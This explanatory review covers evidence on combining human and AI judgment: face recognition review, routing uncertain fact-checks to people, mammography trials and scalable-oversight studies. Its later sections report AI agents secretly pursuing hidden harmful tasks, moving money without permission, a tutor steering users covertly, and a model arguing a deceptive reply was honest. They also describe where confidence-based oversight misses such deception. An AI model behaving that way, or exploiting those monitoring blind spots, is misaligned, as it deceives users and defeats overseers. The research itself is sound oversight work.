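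This is bad news for the oversight of capable systems, where the machine is increasingly the better judge. It fits the seven medical studies, in which complementarity appeared only where the doctors were slightly ahead of the AI. Human judgment can still be useful, though. Reviewers in the time-pressure study had been right on many of the cases the machine got wrong before they saw its verdict, but the procedure lost some of those correct judgments.

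In more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues covered, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. The −0.23 is therefore evidence about assistance, and very little evidence about fusion or routing. Citing it as proof that people and machines can't complement each other overstates it. The baseline is also slightly too strict, because it uses whichever source scored higher in each experiment, and when the two scores are close, the higher one tends to be lucky.

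### Choosing a face from a list

A reviewer who gets a candidate list has to pick one of the faces the software found, or none of them, rather than accept or reject a single verdict.

For *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), White, Dunn and colleagues built such lists with the software that Australia's passport office used to catch people applying under a second name. For each applicant, the software picked the eight most similar faces from more than a million passport photographs. In half of the lists, the researchers replaced the lowest-ranked face with an older photograph of the applicant. The 36 students in the first experiment judged 300 lists each.

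They were right on 45.1% of the lists for adults, 41.1% for adolescents and 39.0% for children. Someone who answered "not there" every time would have scored 50%.

The second experiment tested passport staff. The 24 who reviewed such lists in their daily work, and had been in the job for eight years on average, did no better than untrained people. Seven specialist facial examiners scored 20 percentage points higher than both groups. This gap suggests that selection, training or both can matter a great deal, though seven people are too few to tell how much.

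Long practice alone doesn't seem to be enough. *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014) had already found that passport officers comparing people with photo ID, without any software, accepted 14% of the photographs that showed someone else. The officers were no more accurate than students, and experienced officers were no better than new ones.

A weak reviewer can miss most of the matches that a good search finds. In a benchmark with police photographs, the software put the right person among its top eight about 90% of the time. According to Carragher and Hancock, the participants in the 2015 study picked the right face from 45% of the lists that contained it. If both figures applied to the same search, the software and reviewer together would find only about 40% of the people they were looking for. The participants also picked someone from about 55%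 of the lists that did not contain the applicant. Nearly all lists in a passport office are of that kind, because nearly all applicants are honest. Staff there must learn to answer "not there" most of the time, which makes them more likely to miss the rare fraud.

A police facial recognition search shows the user information besides the faces themselves. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) asked 149 people to compare a criminal's photograph with three candidates, none of whom was the criminal. In one task, the researchers randomly assigned the candidates confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84. People thought the candidate with the highest score looked most like the criminal, but they chose all three about equally often.

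In the other task, the candidates came with random biographical details. Among people who chose someone, 51% chose the man with earlier convictions for similar crimes. Another 26% chose the man who was supposedly in prison at the time of the crime, which should have ruled him out, and 23% chose a military veteran. The comparison between scores and biography is shaky, because the first task used only white faces and the second only Black ones. Most people also failed the attention check.

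More worryingly, 74% of people picked an innocent man in the first task and 57% did in the second, even though they could answer "none of them". The researchers compare a candidate list like this to a police line-up made up only of suspects. Most people in a normal line-up are known to be innocent, so a careless witness will often pick one of them and reveal the mistake, whereas every wrong choice from a candidate list produces a new suspect. Among other safeguards, the researchers suggest hiding the software's scores until the reviewer has recorded a decision.

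### Wrongful arrests after a false match

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches from a shop. A face recognition search had compared a frame from the shop's security video with a state database and returned his old driving licence photograph. The police put that photograph in a line-up of six and showed it to a security contractor, who picked him. She had seen the thief only in the same video. Police held Williams for about 30 hours, and prosecutors later dropped the case.

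People checked the software's answer more than once, but their checks shared its error. The software had chosen Williams because he resembled the man in the video, and the contractor then had to say which of six men most resembled the man in the video. Her answer repeated the software's evidence and added almost no new evidence. Amin and colleagues describe this kind of double counting, but here the court papers presented it as a witness identification.

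Using a witness who was present doesn't solve the problem, because the software is good at finding people whom witnesses will confuse with the culprit. In 2025, New York police arrested a man after a face search and after a victim identified him in a photo line-up. He was about eight inches taller than the person she had first described. The police had this independent evidence that the match was wrong before they arrested him.

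Many of the people who run these searches have no training in comparing faces. Stewart and Kukucka cite a 2023 report by the US Government Accountability Office, which found that only 5% of the FBI agents using face recognition had completed formal training. Untrained users across seven federal agencies had run nearly 60,000 searches.

No one knows how often a reviewer stops a false match, because those cases leave no arrest to investigate, so the known arrests can't give an error rate for police review. They do show where review fails, and Detroit's 2024 settlement with Williams addresses that failure. Detroit police may no longer arrest someone based only on a face recognition result or on a line-up that directly follows one. They need other evidence linking the person to the crime.

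## Sending the cases the machine is unsure of to people

Routing keeps reviewers away from most of the machine's correct answers, which they might wrongly overrule, by asking them only about the cases it is most likely to get wrong. People can then be less accurate than the machine overall and still raise accuracy, as long as they do better on the cases that reach them:

gain over the machine alone = share of cases sent to people × (people's accuracy on those cases − machine's accuracy on those cases)

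If people receive 10% of the cases and are 20 points more accurate on them than the machine, overall accuracy rises by 2 points. Gains are usually small, because an accurate machine leaves few cases on which people do better. Overall accuracy falls if people receive cases on which they are less accurate than the machine.

### Turning repeated answers into a routing rule

The rule needs an estimate of how likely the machine is to be wrong on a particular case. For a language model, one way to get this is to ask the same question many times. These models choose their words partly at random, so repeated runs can end in different answers, and a model whose answer keeps changing is more likely to be wrong. In their fact-checking study, Jain and colleagues used this idea in four steps:

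1. Run the model 50 times on the same sentence and discard any run whose output breaks the required format. On average, about 33 runs remained.
2. Take the most common verdict, "accurate" or "inaccurate", as the model's answer.
3. Take the share of the remaining runs that gave this verdict as the model's confidence. With two possible verdicts, it is always at least 0.5.
4. If the confidence is above 0.62, use the model's answer. Otherwise, have several people rate the sentence and use their majority verdict.

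For example, if the model rates a sentence accurate in 20 of 33 runs, its confidence is 0.61 and people decide. If it does so in 21 runs, its confidence is 0.64 and its answer counts. Chance therefore affects which sentences near the cut-off go to people. If the model would give the same verdict on a sentence 70% of the time in the long run, there is still about a one-in-six chance that the sentence goes to people after only 33 runs.

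Agreement between runs measures consistency, not accuracy. A model that finds the same misleading web page every time can make the same error in all 33 runs. Someone therefore has to check the confidence against known answers before relying on it. Here, confidence matched accuracy fairly well. On sentences with a confidence between 0.5 and 0.62, the model was right 60.5% of the time, and its accuracy rose with its confidence.

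The approach is older than today's language models. Jain and colleagues trace it to selective prediction, in which a model answers only when it is confident enough. Geifman and El-Yaniv applied selective prediction to deep neural networks in 2017. Learning to defer, which Madras and colleagues proposed in 2018, also takes into account how well the human is likely to do, so a model can keep a hard case that a person would find even harder. The DeepMind rule is the simpler kind, because it uses only the model's confidence and relies on people being better wherever that is low. Research on learning to defer has mostly treated human accuracy as fixed, which proved a poor assumption in the DeepMind study.

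### Where the gain on 1,918 sentences came from

The sentences came from answers that Gemini gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. The paper's example is "These elements act as fertilizers for algae", from an answer about why some lakes are green. The AI rater was a Gemini 1.5 Pro model further trained on skilled people's fact-checks. It split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. A sentence counted as accurate only if all its claims did.

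The routing rule sent 280 of the 1,918 sentences to people. The middle row of this table follows from the other two:

| Model's confidence | Sentences | AI alone | Human majority | Routed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 or lower | 280 | 60.5% | 71.3% | 71.3% |
| Above 0.62 | 1,638 | 92.4% | 82.2% | 92.4% |
| All sentences | 1,918 | 87.7% | 80.6% | 89.3% |

On the 280 sentences the AI was unsure of, people's majority verdicts were right on about 30 more of them than the AI's were. Thirty sentences are 1.6% of the 1,918 total, so this complementarity accounts for the whole rise in accuracy from 87.7% for the AI alone to 89.3% when people judged the uncertain sentences.

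The paper's appendix gives the human majority's accuracy on all sentences as 84.7% instead of 80.6%, without explaining the difference. Both figures are below the AI's accuracy.

Nearly half of the AI's 236 or so errors were among the 280 sentences sent to reviewers. The AI was confident in the other 125 or so, so no reviewer saw them. Even perfect reviewers could therefore have raised overall accuracy only to 93.5%. Sending more sentences to reviewers would have shown them more of these errors, but also many more correct answers, and the reviewers were less accurate than the AI. Routing beat the AI alone only at cut-offs below 0.74.

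Those 30 extra correct verdicts also took a lot of human work, about two hours each. People gave about 1,540 ratings, at 5.5 per sentence, and the study's average pace was 25 ratings an hour. Having people rate everything would have taken nearly seven times as long and produced a less accurate result.

### What to show the people who get the hard cases

The AI searches the web and reasons about each sentence before it goes to people. On the sentences they receive, the AI's verdict is worse than the raters', which is a reason to hide its work from them, though hiding all of it seems wasteful.

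Jain and colleagues tested the options on ten separate groups of about 72 raters each. One group worked without help. Eight saw different parts of the AI's output, which could include search results, quotations selected as evidence, reasoning, verdicts and the confidence score. The last group saw a "debate" made up of two complete outputs supporting opposite verdicts.

The table shows how accurate individual raters were on the 280 sentences under three of these conditions. The 45% is an estimate calculated from the other figures in its row.

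| Shown to raters | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong | All 280 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

Seeing the AI's reasoning and verdicts together made raters much more accurate when the AI was right, but over-reliance made them less accurate by about as much when it was wrong. Since the AI was right on only about 60% of these sentences, most of the benefit was lost, and the remaining gain was not statistically significant. Evidence without conclusions helped less when the AI was right but did no measurable harm when the AI was wrong, so it gave the best overall result.

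Average accuracy can hide over-reliance on the AI. In *Scalable Oversight*, a talk given before the results were available, Sophie Bridgers, the study's co-first author, describes how assistance can raise raters' average accuracy while making them worse on the cases where the AI errs. The team therefore looked separately at the cases the AI got right and those it got wrong.

The best display also depends on which cases people receive. If the effects in the table stayed the same size on the sentences above the cut-off, where the AI was right 92% of the time, showing evidence, reasoning and verdicts together would raise raters' accuracy by about 12 points, and showing evidence alone would raise it by about 8. A team that tested its displays on all cases could choose the one with verdicts, then find that it helped little on the cases it sent to people. In a later experiment without routing,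 where people rated every sentence, those with AI help did better than those without it, but no display made them more accurate than the AI.

Showing raters the AI's evidence without its verdict may help even when the verdict is wrong. The AI can find the right page but misread it, and a rater who sees the quotation can still read it correctly, with no verdict to copy. Raters also took longer when they saw evidence than when they had no help, perhaps because they opened the linked pages.

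Showing a verdict with a confidence score also led to over-reliance, even without any reasoning. Jain and colleagues found no statistically significant harm from showing a verdict alone or reasoning without a verdict. But the largest drop among those displays was almost the same size as the drop for a verdict with a confidence score (0.343 against 0.356 on the scale of the statistical analysis), so it would be unwise to conclude that a verdict alone is safe.

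The debate didn't cause over-reliance, but it didn't improve accuracy either. Its raters were 64.9% accurate, the lowest of any group, though not significantly lower than people working without help. They had to read twice as much text as any other group, and nobody had trained the AI to argue both sides. Many raters may have ignored the debate.

In a further experiment, raters earned a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80% of their verdicts right. Those who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still did much worse than unaided raters when the AI was wrong. The benefit of evidence was 6 points without a bonus but 3.5 points with one, which was no longer statistically significant.

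The case for evidence is therefore promising but fairly weak. Its overall advantage had a p-value of 0.023, which is not very strong for the best of nine comparisons with the same control group. Evidence could also have done some harm despite the finding of "no measurable harm". Judging by the precision of the study's other estimates, a drop of five or six points in accuracy on the sentences the AI got wrong could have gone undetected.

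### Practice and the 91.3% result

The ten groups were too small for reliable majority votes, so Jain and colleagues repeated the evidence condition with 264 raters. On the 280 uncertain sentences, individuals were right 75.1% of the time and majority votes were right 84.5% of the time. Using the majority votes for these sentences raised accuracy on the whole set to 91.3%, the best result in the study and 3.6 points above the AI alone. That gain is about three fifths of what perfect reviewers would have added at this cut-off.

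Evidence may not explain all of the improvement from 89.3% to 91.3%. The 89.3% figure used ratings from the first experiment, while the 91.3% figure came from a later experiment that was open to everyone who had taken part before. Later still, unaided raters reached 74.1% on the same 280 sentences, only one point below individual raters who had seen evidence. The researchers acknowledge that practice could have contributed to the result.

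That later round had four experiments with about 470 people in each. Unaided individuals were right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1% in the first round. Routing to a majority vote of unaided raters gave 90.3% accuracy, although each sentence had only 3.6 ratings on average. Routing to a single unaided rater would have given 89.7%, slightly more than the first round's panels achieved. For an organisation that pays for each rating, experienced raters could be a better investment than larger panels.

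Showing raters evidence no longer made a clear difference, and routed accuracy with it was 90.5%. Showing the AI's whole output, including its confidence, lowered individual accuracy on the uncertain sentences from 74.1% to 70.0% and routed accuracy to 88.9%. That was still better than the AI's 87.7%, but worse than leaving practised raters to judge without help.

It isn't certain that practice made the raters better. The researchers did not assign raters different amounts of practice, and weaker raters may have been less likely to return. Some had also worked on other teams' fact-checking tasks. Whatever the cause, a display that helped one group of raters did not help a more accurate group a few experiments later, so an organisation can't test its display once and rely on the result.

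### How far the fact-checking result can be trusted

Jain and colleagues chose the 0.62 cut-off because it was among those that gave the highest accuracy on the 1,918 sentences, then reported the accuracy on those same sentences. Some of the gain may therefore be luck. If the AI happened to do unusually badly on sentences just below 0.62, that would have made the cut-off look better than it is. Even without this problem, the 1.6-point gain is uncertain, with a plausible range of 0.5 to 2.7 points by a rough calculation from the paper's test statistic.

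The later experiments partly test the 0.62 cut-off, which still worked well with new ratings. The best cut-off for unaided majorities, 0.70, was only a tenth of a point better. But the sentences and the AI's answers were the same, so if 0.62 suited those answers by chance, it would have done so again. A proper test would fix the cut-off on one set of sentences and measure the gain on another.

The reference answers may also contain mistakes, because they are majority verdicts from three trained human fact-checkers. The researchers checked some of them and found them very accurate, but mistakes are most likely on difficult sentences, and the whole gain comes from about 30 of those. If the same web pages misled both ordinary raters and trained fact-checkers, their shared mistakes would count as human successes. The AI also learned from human fact-checks, so it might share some of these mistakes,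 and the size of the bias is hard to guess.

In a post on the Alignment Forum, Bridgers, Jain and colleagues argue that human judgment is by definition the right reference for questions about human values. They describe these questions as cases where people are always more accurate than AI, which would be a reason to send them to people however confident the model is. One commenter objected that people answer such questions inconsistently and that a sufficiently capable AI could predict what a human committee would decide. Bridgers replied that an action no human would endorse cannot be in line with human values. Measuring accuracy can't settle this dispute, because the two sides disagree about what counts as the correct answer.

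The result comes from one task and one model, which is now several generations old. The rule worked because the AI's accuracy fell faster than people's as its confidence dropped. Xu and colleagues found that this doesn't happen everywhere. Anyone who replaces the model would have to measure both accuracies again, because a better model could be unsure about sentences that people find just as hard.

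The people in the study were not experts either. In the talk, Bridgers ranks the raters below the AI and the AI below expert fact-checkers. Sending the 280 sentences to experts might have produced a larger gain, but the study couldn't have measured it fairly because its answer key came from trained fact-checkers.

### AI triage of mammograms

The MASAI trial in Sweden tested a related method on a much larger scale, in breast cancer screening. Two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram in Sweden. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard procedure or to one in which an AI system first scored each mammogram's cancer risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, an early safety analysis by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues,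 reports that 92% of the mammograms in the AI group needed only one reader.

The AI's verdict determined only how many radiologists examined each woman's images and never replaced a radiologist's verdict, so this is not routing in the strict sense. The radiologists also saw the risk score and, when it was 8 or higher, marks on suspicious areas, so the trial combined triage with assistance. They had instructions to call back the 1% of women with the highest scores unless the alarm was obviously false.

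Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* that the AI-supported procedure found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and required 44% fewer readings. The false alarm rate was not significantly higher.

The final results concern interval cancers, which screening does not detect and which doctors diagnose before the next screening or within two years of the last one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it. This met the trial's main goal of showing that AI support did not raise the rate by more than 20%. The trial did not show that AI support lowers the rate, because the plausible range ran from 35% fewer interval cancers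 to 18% more. The headline of Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* therefore overstates the evidence by reporting fewer missed cancers, since the difference was 82 cases with AI support against 93 without it.

Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was clearly higher with AI support, at 80.5% (338 caught, 82 missed) against 73.8% with standard reading (262 caught, 93 missed). But random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of women with cancer, and the totals are 420 and 355. Without AI support, some of the extra cancers would probably have come to light after the two years of follow-up, and others might never have caused illness. Finding those others raises measured sensitivity without benefiting anyone.

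No result from MASAI could have shown complementarity, because no group in the trial relied on the AI alone. The trial compared radiologists who had AI support with radiologists who did not, so a better result in the first group is augmentation. In both groups, screening correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer (its specificity). The trial's results are compatible with the AI alone catching 75% of cancers at that specificity, in which case the radiologists added to its accuracy, or 85%, in which case they reduced it.

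The published risk scores don't settle the question either. In the safety analysis, 2,875 women had a score of 10. Radiologists called back 416 of them, and 208 of those had cancer. They also found 36 cancers among women with lower scores. If the AI alone had called back everyone with a score of 10, it would have found the same 208 cancers but raised more than 2,600 false alarms. A stricter cut-off would have reduced the false alarms but missed more cancers. These counts include only cancers that radiologists found after seeing the AI's score, so they don't test the AI independently.

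ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, comes closer to the missing comparison. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*, had two radiologists and an AI read the mammograms of 55,581 women independently. If any of the three saw something suspicious, two radiologists discussed the case with the AI's output in front of them and decided whether to call the woman back. The researchers could then work out what each combination of first readers would have found:

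| First readers | Cancers found | Women called back without cancer |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 246 | 615 |
| Two radiologists | 250 | 1,379 |
| One radiologist and the AI | 261 | 1,295 |
| Two radiologists and the AI | 269 | 1,447 |

One radiologist and the AI found more cancers than two radiologists did, with fewer false alarms. Compared with the AI alone, they found 15 more cancers but called back 680 more healthy women, about 45 for each extra cancer. Whether this counts as complementarity depends on how many false alarms one more detected cancer is worth. Finding more cancers isn't enough to show it, because one suspicious reading sends a case to discussion, so adding a radiologist's reading to the AI's can never reduce the number found. Even the AI-alone result involved people, since radiologists discussed the 3,162 women the AI flagged and called back only 861 of them.

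*AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) reports a Spanish trial of routing in the strict sense, with 31,301 women. The AI cleared low-risk mammograms alone, and two radiologists read the rest with its help. Compared with standard double reading of the same women's mammograms, this cut the radiologists' workload by 64% and raised detection from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women. It also called back 15% more women, too many to meet the trial's standard for recalls. Again, the trial did not compare the combination with the AI alone.

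England launched a much larger trial in November 2026, which will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). To test whether people and AI together beat either alone, such a trial needs to record the AI's own result for every mammogram, using a cut-off fixed in advance, and follow up the women the AI would have cleared.

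MASAI could still supply part of this evidence. The AI never analysed the control group's mammograms during the trial, but Lång and colleagues planned to store the trial's images so that researchers could run newer algorithms on them. Running the trial's own AI on the control group's images would show how it compares with radiologists who never saw its scores. The comparison would put the AI at some disadvantage, because a cancer that only the AI detected would count as a false alarm if nobody diagnosed it within two years.

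## Results on deception, unsafe actions and other safety tasks

Routing raised accuracy on fact-checking, where a person with a web browser can often settle the question. People overseeing AI systems also have to judge whether an assistant is deceiving its user or whether an agent's plan is dangerous, and a web search seldom settles those questions. Research on using AI to help people make these judgments is called "scalable oversight" or "amplified oversight". Bridgers and colleagues describe its purpose as amplifying people's ability to oversee increasingly powerful systems.

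*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, a 2022 paper from Anthropic, found that people who could chat with an unreliable language model answered questions much better than either the model did alone or they did unaided. This was an encouraging early example of complementarity, but the model was weak by later standards.

Two years later, McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to point out bugs in computer code (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). According to a review by Shi and colleagues, CriticGPT improved people's performance, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone. For bugs found, this result is augmentation. McAleese and colleagues also found that the teams reported fewer imaginary bugs than the model alone, so programmers might still prefer the team when false alarms take a long time to check.

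### Four extra correct answers out of 952

Xu and colleagues tested in May 2026 whether the fact-checking result extends to other tasks. They collected 1,886 items from nine sources, covering expert knowledge, web research, long texts, puzzles and deception. They dropped 300 simple factual questions because GPT-5-mini got 98% of them right. They used 40% of the rest to set their routing rules and tested the rules on the remaining 952.

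To build the rules, the researchers asked both the model and the people how sure they were, converted the replies into estimates of accuracy, and searched for cut-offs at which a person's answer should replace the model's. The best rules scored 69.3%, compared with 68.9% for the model alone, a gain of four items. Judging by the results for each source, three of these were web research questions and one was a graduate-level science question, so none involved deception.

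People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of items, so even an oracle that always chose the correct answer when either had it would have scored about 78%. The routers achieved roughly a twentieth of the oracle's gain over the model alone, and they used the model's answer on nearly every item.

A gain of four items could easily be luck. The researchers had planned for about 1,500 items, enough to detect the 1.6-point gain that Jain and colleagues found in fact-checking. Both the test set and the gain turned out smaller, and they estimate that their study had a 5.4% chance of detecting an effect of this size. Such a test reports an effect 5% of the time even when there is none, so the study can neither confirm nor rule out a gain of 0.4 points.

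### Confidence fails on the deception tasks

Three of the nine sources consisted of transcripts, and the task was to judge whether the AI assistant's behaviour was suspicious. In Hidden Agenda, a tutor may be steering a user towards a concealed goal. In Web of Lies, an assistant may be defending a false answer. In SHADE-Arena, an agent doing office work may also be secretly carrying out a harmful task.

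People did relatively well on two of these tasks. Their majority votes were right on 83% of the Hidden Agenda transcripts and 73% of the Web of Lies transcripts, while the model was right on 82% of each. On SHADE-Arena, both did poorly, with people's majority votes right on 42% of transcripts and the model right on 58%. About two thirds of the SHADE-Arena transcripts were labeled "deceptive", so calling every transcript suspicious would have been more accurate than either.

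Some of the apparent errors may be due to wrong labels. The researchers labelled a SHADE-Arena transcript deceptive only if the agent completed its hidden task. An agent that tried and failed could therefore be labelled not deceptive, and a judge who noticed the attempt would be marked wrong. Shi and colleagues, who used 106 transcripts from the same benchmark, found a similar case when they read a transcript on which people had supposedly relied too much on the machine. The harmful behaviour the machine had described was really in the transcript.

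The larger problem for routing was that the model was about as confident in its wrong answers on the deception transcripts as in its correct ones, which rescaling the confidence scores cannot fix. AUC can also measure this, as the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Xu and colleagues tried 39 ways of calculating confidence. The best reached an AUC of 0.81 on a sample from all the tasks, but all 39 scored about 0.5 on the deception transcripts.

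The finding is less firm than the number of methods suggests, because many of them need repeated answers to the same question, which the researchers had for only 30 of the 306 deception transcripts. The 0.81 also overstates performance, since a confidence measure can score well on a mixture of tasks just by being lower on the hard ones, without identifying any errors within a task.

Shi and colleagues later retested the idea on some of the same items with Qwen3.5-9B, a small model whose internals researchers can inspect. They trained an add-on that uses the question, the model's reasoning and its answer to predict whether the answer is right. On SHADE-Arena and Web of Lies, the add-on averaged an AUC of 0.73, compared with 0.62 for counting how often five repeated answers agreed. So a model's answers to deception questions can give some indication of whether they are right, even when the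 model's own confidence doesn't.

### How splitting up a task lost the question

Xu and colleagues also tested two kinds of assistance on the questions the model was least sure of (122 in the test set). In "top-2" assistance, people saw the model's two likeliest answers, each with a short explanation, before answering themselves. In subtask delegation, the model split the question into parts, answered each one, and referred any part on which its confidence was below 0.8 to a person. It then combined the answers into a final one.

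Top-2 assistance raised individual accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%. But the model's figure is a majority vote over 20 runs, so comparing it with individual accuracy is uneven. When people's answers are also pooled by majority vote, assistance raises their accuracy from 35.2% to 38.5%, and they answer one more question correctly than the model.

Most of the improvement came from questions the model had got right, where people's accuracy rose by 17 points. On questions it had got wrong, accuracy rose by 5 points, which was not statistically significant. Xu and colleagues call this over-reliance, and 61% of answers did follow the model's suggestion when it was wrong. But the averages show no sign that people lost answers they would have got right alone, and most people would have got these questions wrong anyway.

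Delegation got none of the 17 deception transcripts right. The majority answer from unaided people was right on nine, and the model alone was right on 14. (The paper's introduction reports this as a change of zero points, but the detailed results show an accuracy of zero.) The model split one transcript, in which a tutor with a hidden goal talked to a user about gardening, into ten questions about weeds, ground cover and keeping cats away. It split another, in which an agent moved money without permission, into 14 questions about spreadsheet columns and payment checks. None of these questions was about whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously.

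People had no chance to notice, because the model was confident about the gardening and the spreadsheets. It passed only 4% of the Hidden Agenda parts and 2% of the SHADE-Arena parts to a person. Guessing would have got about half of the 17 right, so lower accuracy alone can't explain the result, and the final answers probably no longer addressed the question.

The same method helped where each part was worth knowing on its own. On web research questions that chain several facts together, delegation got 55% right, compared with 45% for unaided people and 30% for the model. On long reading passages, it raised accuracy from 37.5% to 62.5%, but people received almost none of the parts and the model alone also scored 62.5%, so human judgment contributed little to that improvement. On graduate-level science questions, however, accuracy fell from six correct out of 12 to one.

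Shi and colleagues fixed the worst fault in their own version by having the model restate the overall aim and explain how each part relates to it. People scored 71.7% on SHADE-Arena with this version, compared with about 61% unaided. Gemini, the model that provided the help, also scored 71.7% on its own.

### Eight datasets chosen for safety

The October 2026 study by Shi and colleagues is the largest so far on safety tasks. It has 3,957 items from eight datasets, and 416 online raters supplied 35,613 judgments. Three raters voted on each item in each condition. The AI models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview.

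Unaided people got 62.5% of the items right and Sonnet got 65.3%. Only the people were right on 12.7% of items and only Sonnet on 15.5%, so an oracle that always chose the correct judgment when the two differed would have scored 78.0%. With Gemini in place of Sonnet, it would have scored 76.6%. People and models are much closer in accuracy here than in the earlier study, which should favour combining them.

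These totals are a limited measure of success at catching dangerous behaviour, because only about 30% of the items concern deception or unsafe actions. Half test knowledge of the world's cultures or ask which of two chatbot replies a user preferred. The table shows the three datasets on deception and unsafe actions, using only the items that the researchers kept for testing. The last column is the score an oracle would reach if coin flips replaced the people.

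| Task | People | Sonnet | Oracle with people | Oracle with coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should a household robot do this task? | 84.7% | 78.3% | 88.3% | 89.2% |
| Is this message deceptive? | 46.9% | 46.6% | 61.5% | 73.3% |
| Is this agent behaving suspiciously? | about 61% | 68.9% | 84.9% | 84.5% |

The ceiling with people is not clearly higher than the ceiling with coin flips on any of the three tasks. People were clearly more useful than coin flips on the robot task, but that shows in their accuracy, not in the gap that Shi and colleagues present as a substantial opportunity.

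### Help that removed people's corrections

Shi and colleagues tested two forms of assistance. One showed raters three candidate answers from Sonnet, in random order and without its confidence. The other was the repaired version of subtask delegation, run with Gemini. Overall accuracy hardly changed. It was 62.5% unaided, 61.7% with the candidate answers and 64.5% with delegation.

With assistance, people's answers became more like the machine's. On the items Sonnet got wrong, people were right 36.7% of the time unaided and 20.6% with the candidate answers. On the items Gemini got wrong, their accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8% with delegation. On the items Sonnet and Gemini got right, people's accuracy rose by 7 and 12 points, respectively. The share of all items on which people could correct Sonnet, because they were right and it was wrong, fell from 12.7% to about 7%.

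In one example, a user asked a chatbot which statement about eating disorders matched their own demographic group, and the chatbot's answer presumed that the user was male. When the user then asked what their gender was, the chatbot replied that it had no information about it. All three unaided raters correctly called this reply deceptive. Sonnet's suggestions included an argument that the chatbot had truthfully said it didn't know, and a weaker argument that the reply was deceptive. Two of the three raters who saw the suggestions accepted that the reply was honest.

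Hiding the model's ranking didn't prevent this. On the deceptive-message task, when the answer Sonnet ranked first was wrong and another candidate was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time. The reasons shown with the candidate answers may have revealed which one Sonnet ranked first.

On the robot task, more of the detailed unsafe plans passed as safe when people used candidate answers or delegation. Unaided people judged 89.7% of these plans correctly, compared with 81.2% with candidate answers and 84.9% with delegation.

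These comparisons need serious qualification because the researchers ran the three conditions as separate studies and have no record of randomly assigning people to them. Only 11 people made all the unaided judgments on the robot task, about 175 each, so a few unusually careful raters could account for much of the difference there. The assistants also had no web search, while the comparison models did on the two factual datasets. On one of those datasets, the candidate answers lowered people's accuracy by 26 points, and weak suggestions could explain much of that drop.

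Still, the drop on the models' errors appeared with both kinds of assistance and agrees with the over-reliance found in fact-checking. It also hurts routing because a router already uses the model's answer on most of the items the model gets right. People's improvement on those items therefore adds little, while their losses on the model's errors remain. With candidate answers, the routed result on Sonnet's errors was 7 points worse than with unaided raters.

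### Routers mostly learned which task suits whom

Shi and colleagues tried four measures of the models' confidence, several ways of rescaling them and three kinds of routing rule. Across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, rescaling and human-machine pairing, the routed answers were on average 0.3 points less accurate than the better of the two sources alone. This estimate favors routing, because they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the test results.

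Across all the test items, routing between Sonnet and unaided people scored 68.0%, one point above Sonnet alone, a statistically significant difference. The earlier result was less favourable because it compared each router with the better source on each dataset, and people were the better source on the robot task. Using people's answers on that task and Sonnet's on all the others would also have scored 68.0%, by a calculation from the study's figures. A small trial would have been enough to discover this split, without estimating confidence case by case.

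Web research questions were one exception. Routing them between Sonnet and people beat either alone by about five points, much as in the fact-checking study. But Gemini alone scored 89%, three points more than the combination, so using Gemini would have been better and cheaper.

The routers did worst on deception and unsafe actions, the tasks that matter most for safety. Methods that judged by the model's consistency or the question's content all missed the same 59% of the available human corrections on these tasks, compared with 3% or 4% on the other five datasets. On unsafe robot tasks, unanimous wrong answers from Sonnet prevented 39 human corrections. One rule, fitted to Gemini, never chose a person, so it missed all 418 cases in which people could have corrected Gemini.

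Signals from inside a model might reveal errors that are hard to see in its answers. To test this, the researchers trained "probes", small programs that read the numbers a model computes while it processes a question and predict whether its answer is correct. They used Qwen3.5-9B because most leading companies don't give outsiders access to these numbers. They also trained a probe to predict, before Qwen answered, whether a person would do better.

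That last probe sent 96% of the questions to people and got 13 more right, out of about 3,150, than always using people. The gain is 0.4 points, the same as in the study by Xu and colleagues, except that here people were the better source by 12 points. The probe's clearest success was on a set of language and logic puzzles, where it scored 105, compared with 96 for Qwen and 95 for people. It had learned to send questions about pronouns and cartoon captions to people and many of the truth-teller puzzles to Qwen, but it didn't beat the better source on any single type of puzzle.

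None of the methods based on Qwen's internals consistently beat the better single source. One reached 85.5% on the robot task by choosing the human judgment 96% of the time. People alone scored 84.7%, a difference of four items.

### What the disagreements were about

If people and models fail on recognisably different kinds of cases, a router could assign cases by their content instead of by anyone's confidence. Xu and colleagues thought they saw such a pattern, with people better at noticing social manipulation and everyday fraud, and the model better at noticing technical threats or small departures from instructions.

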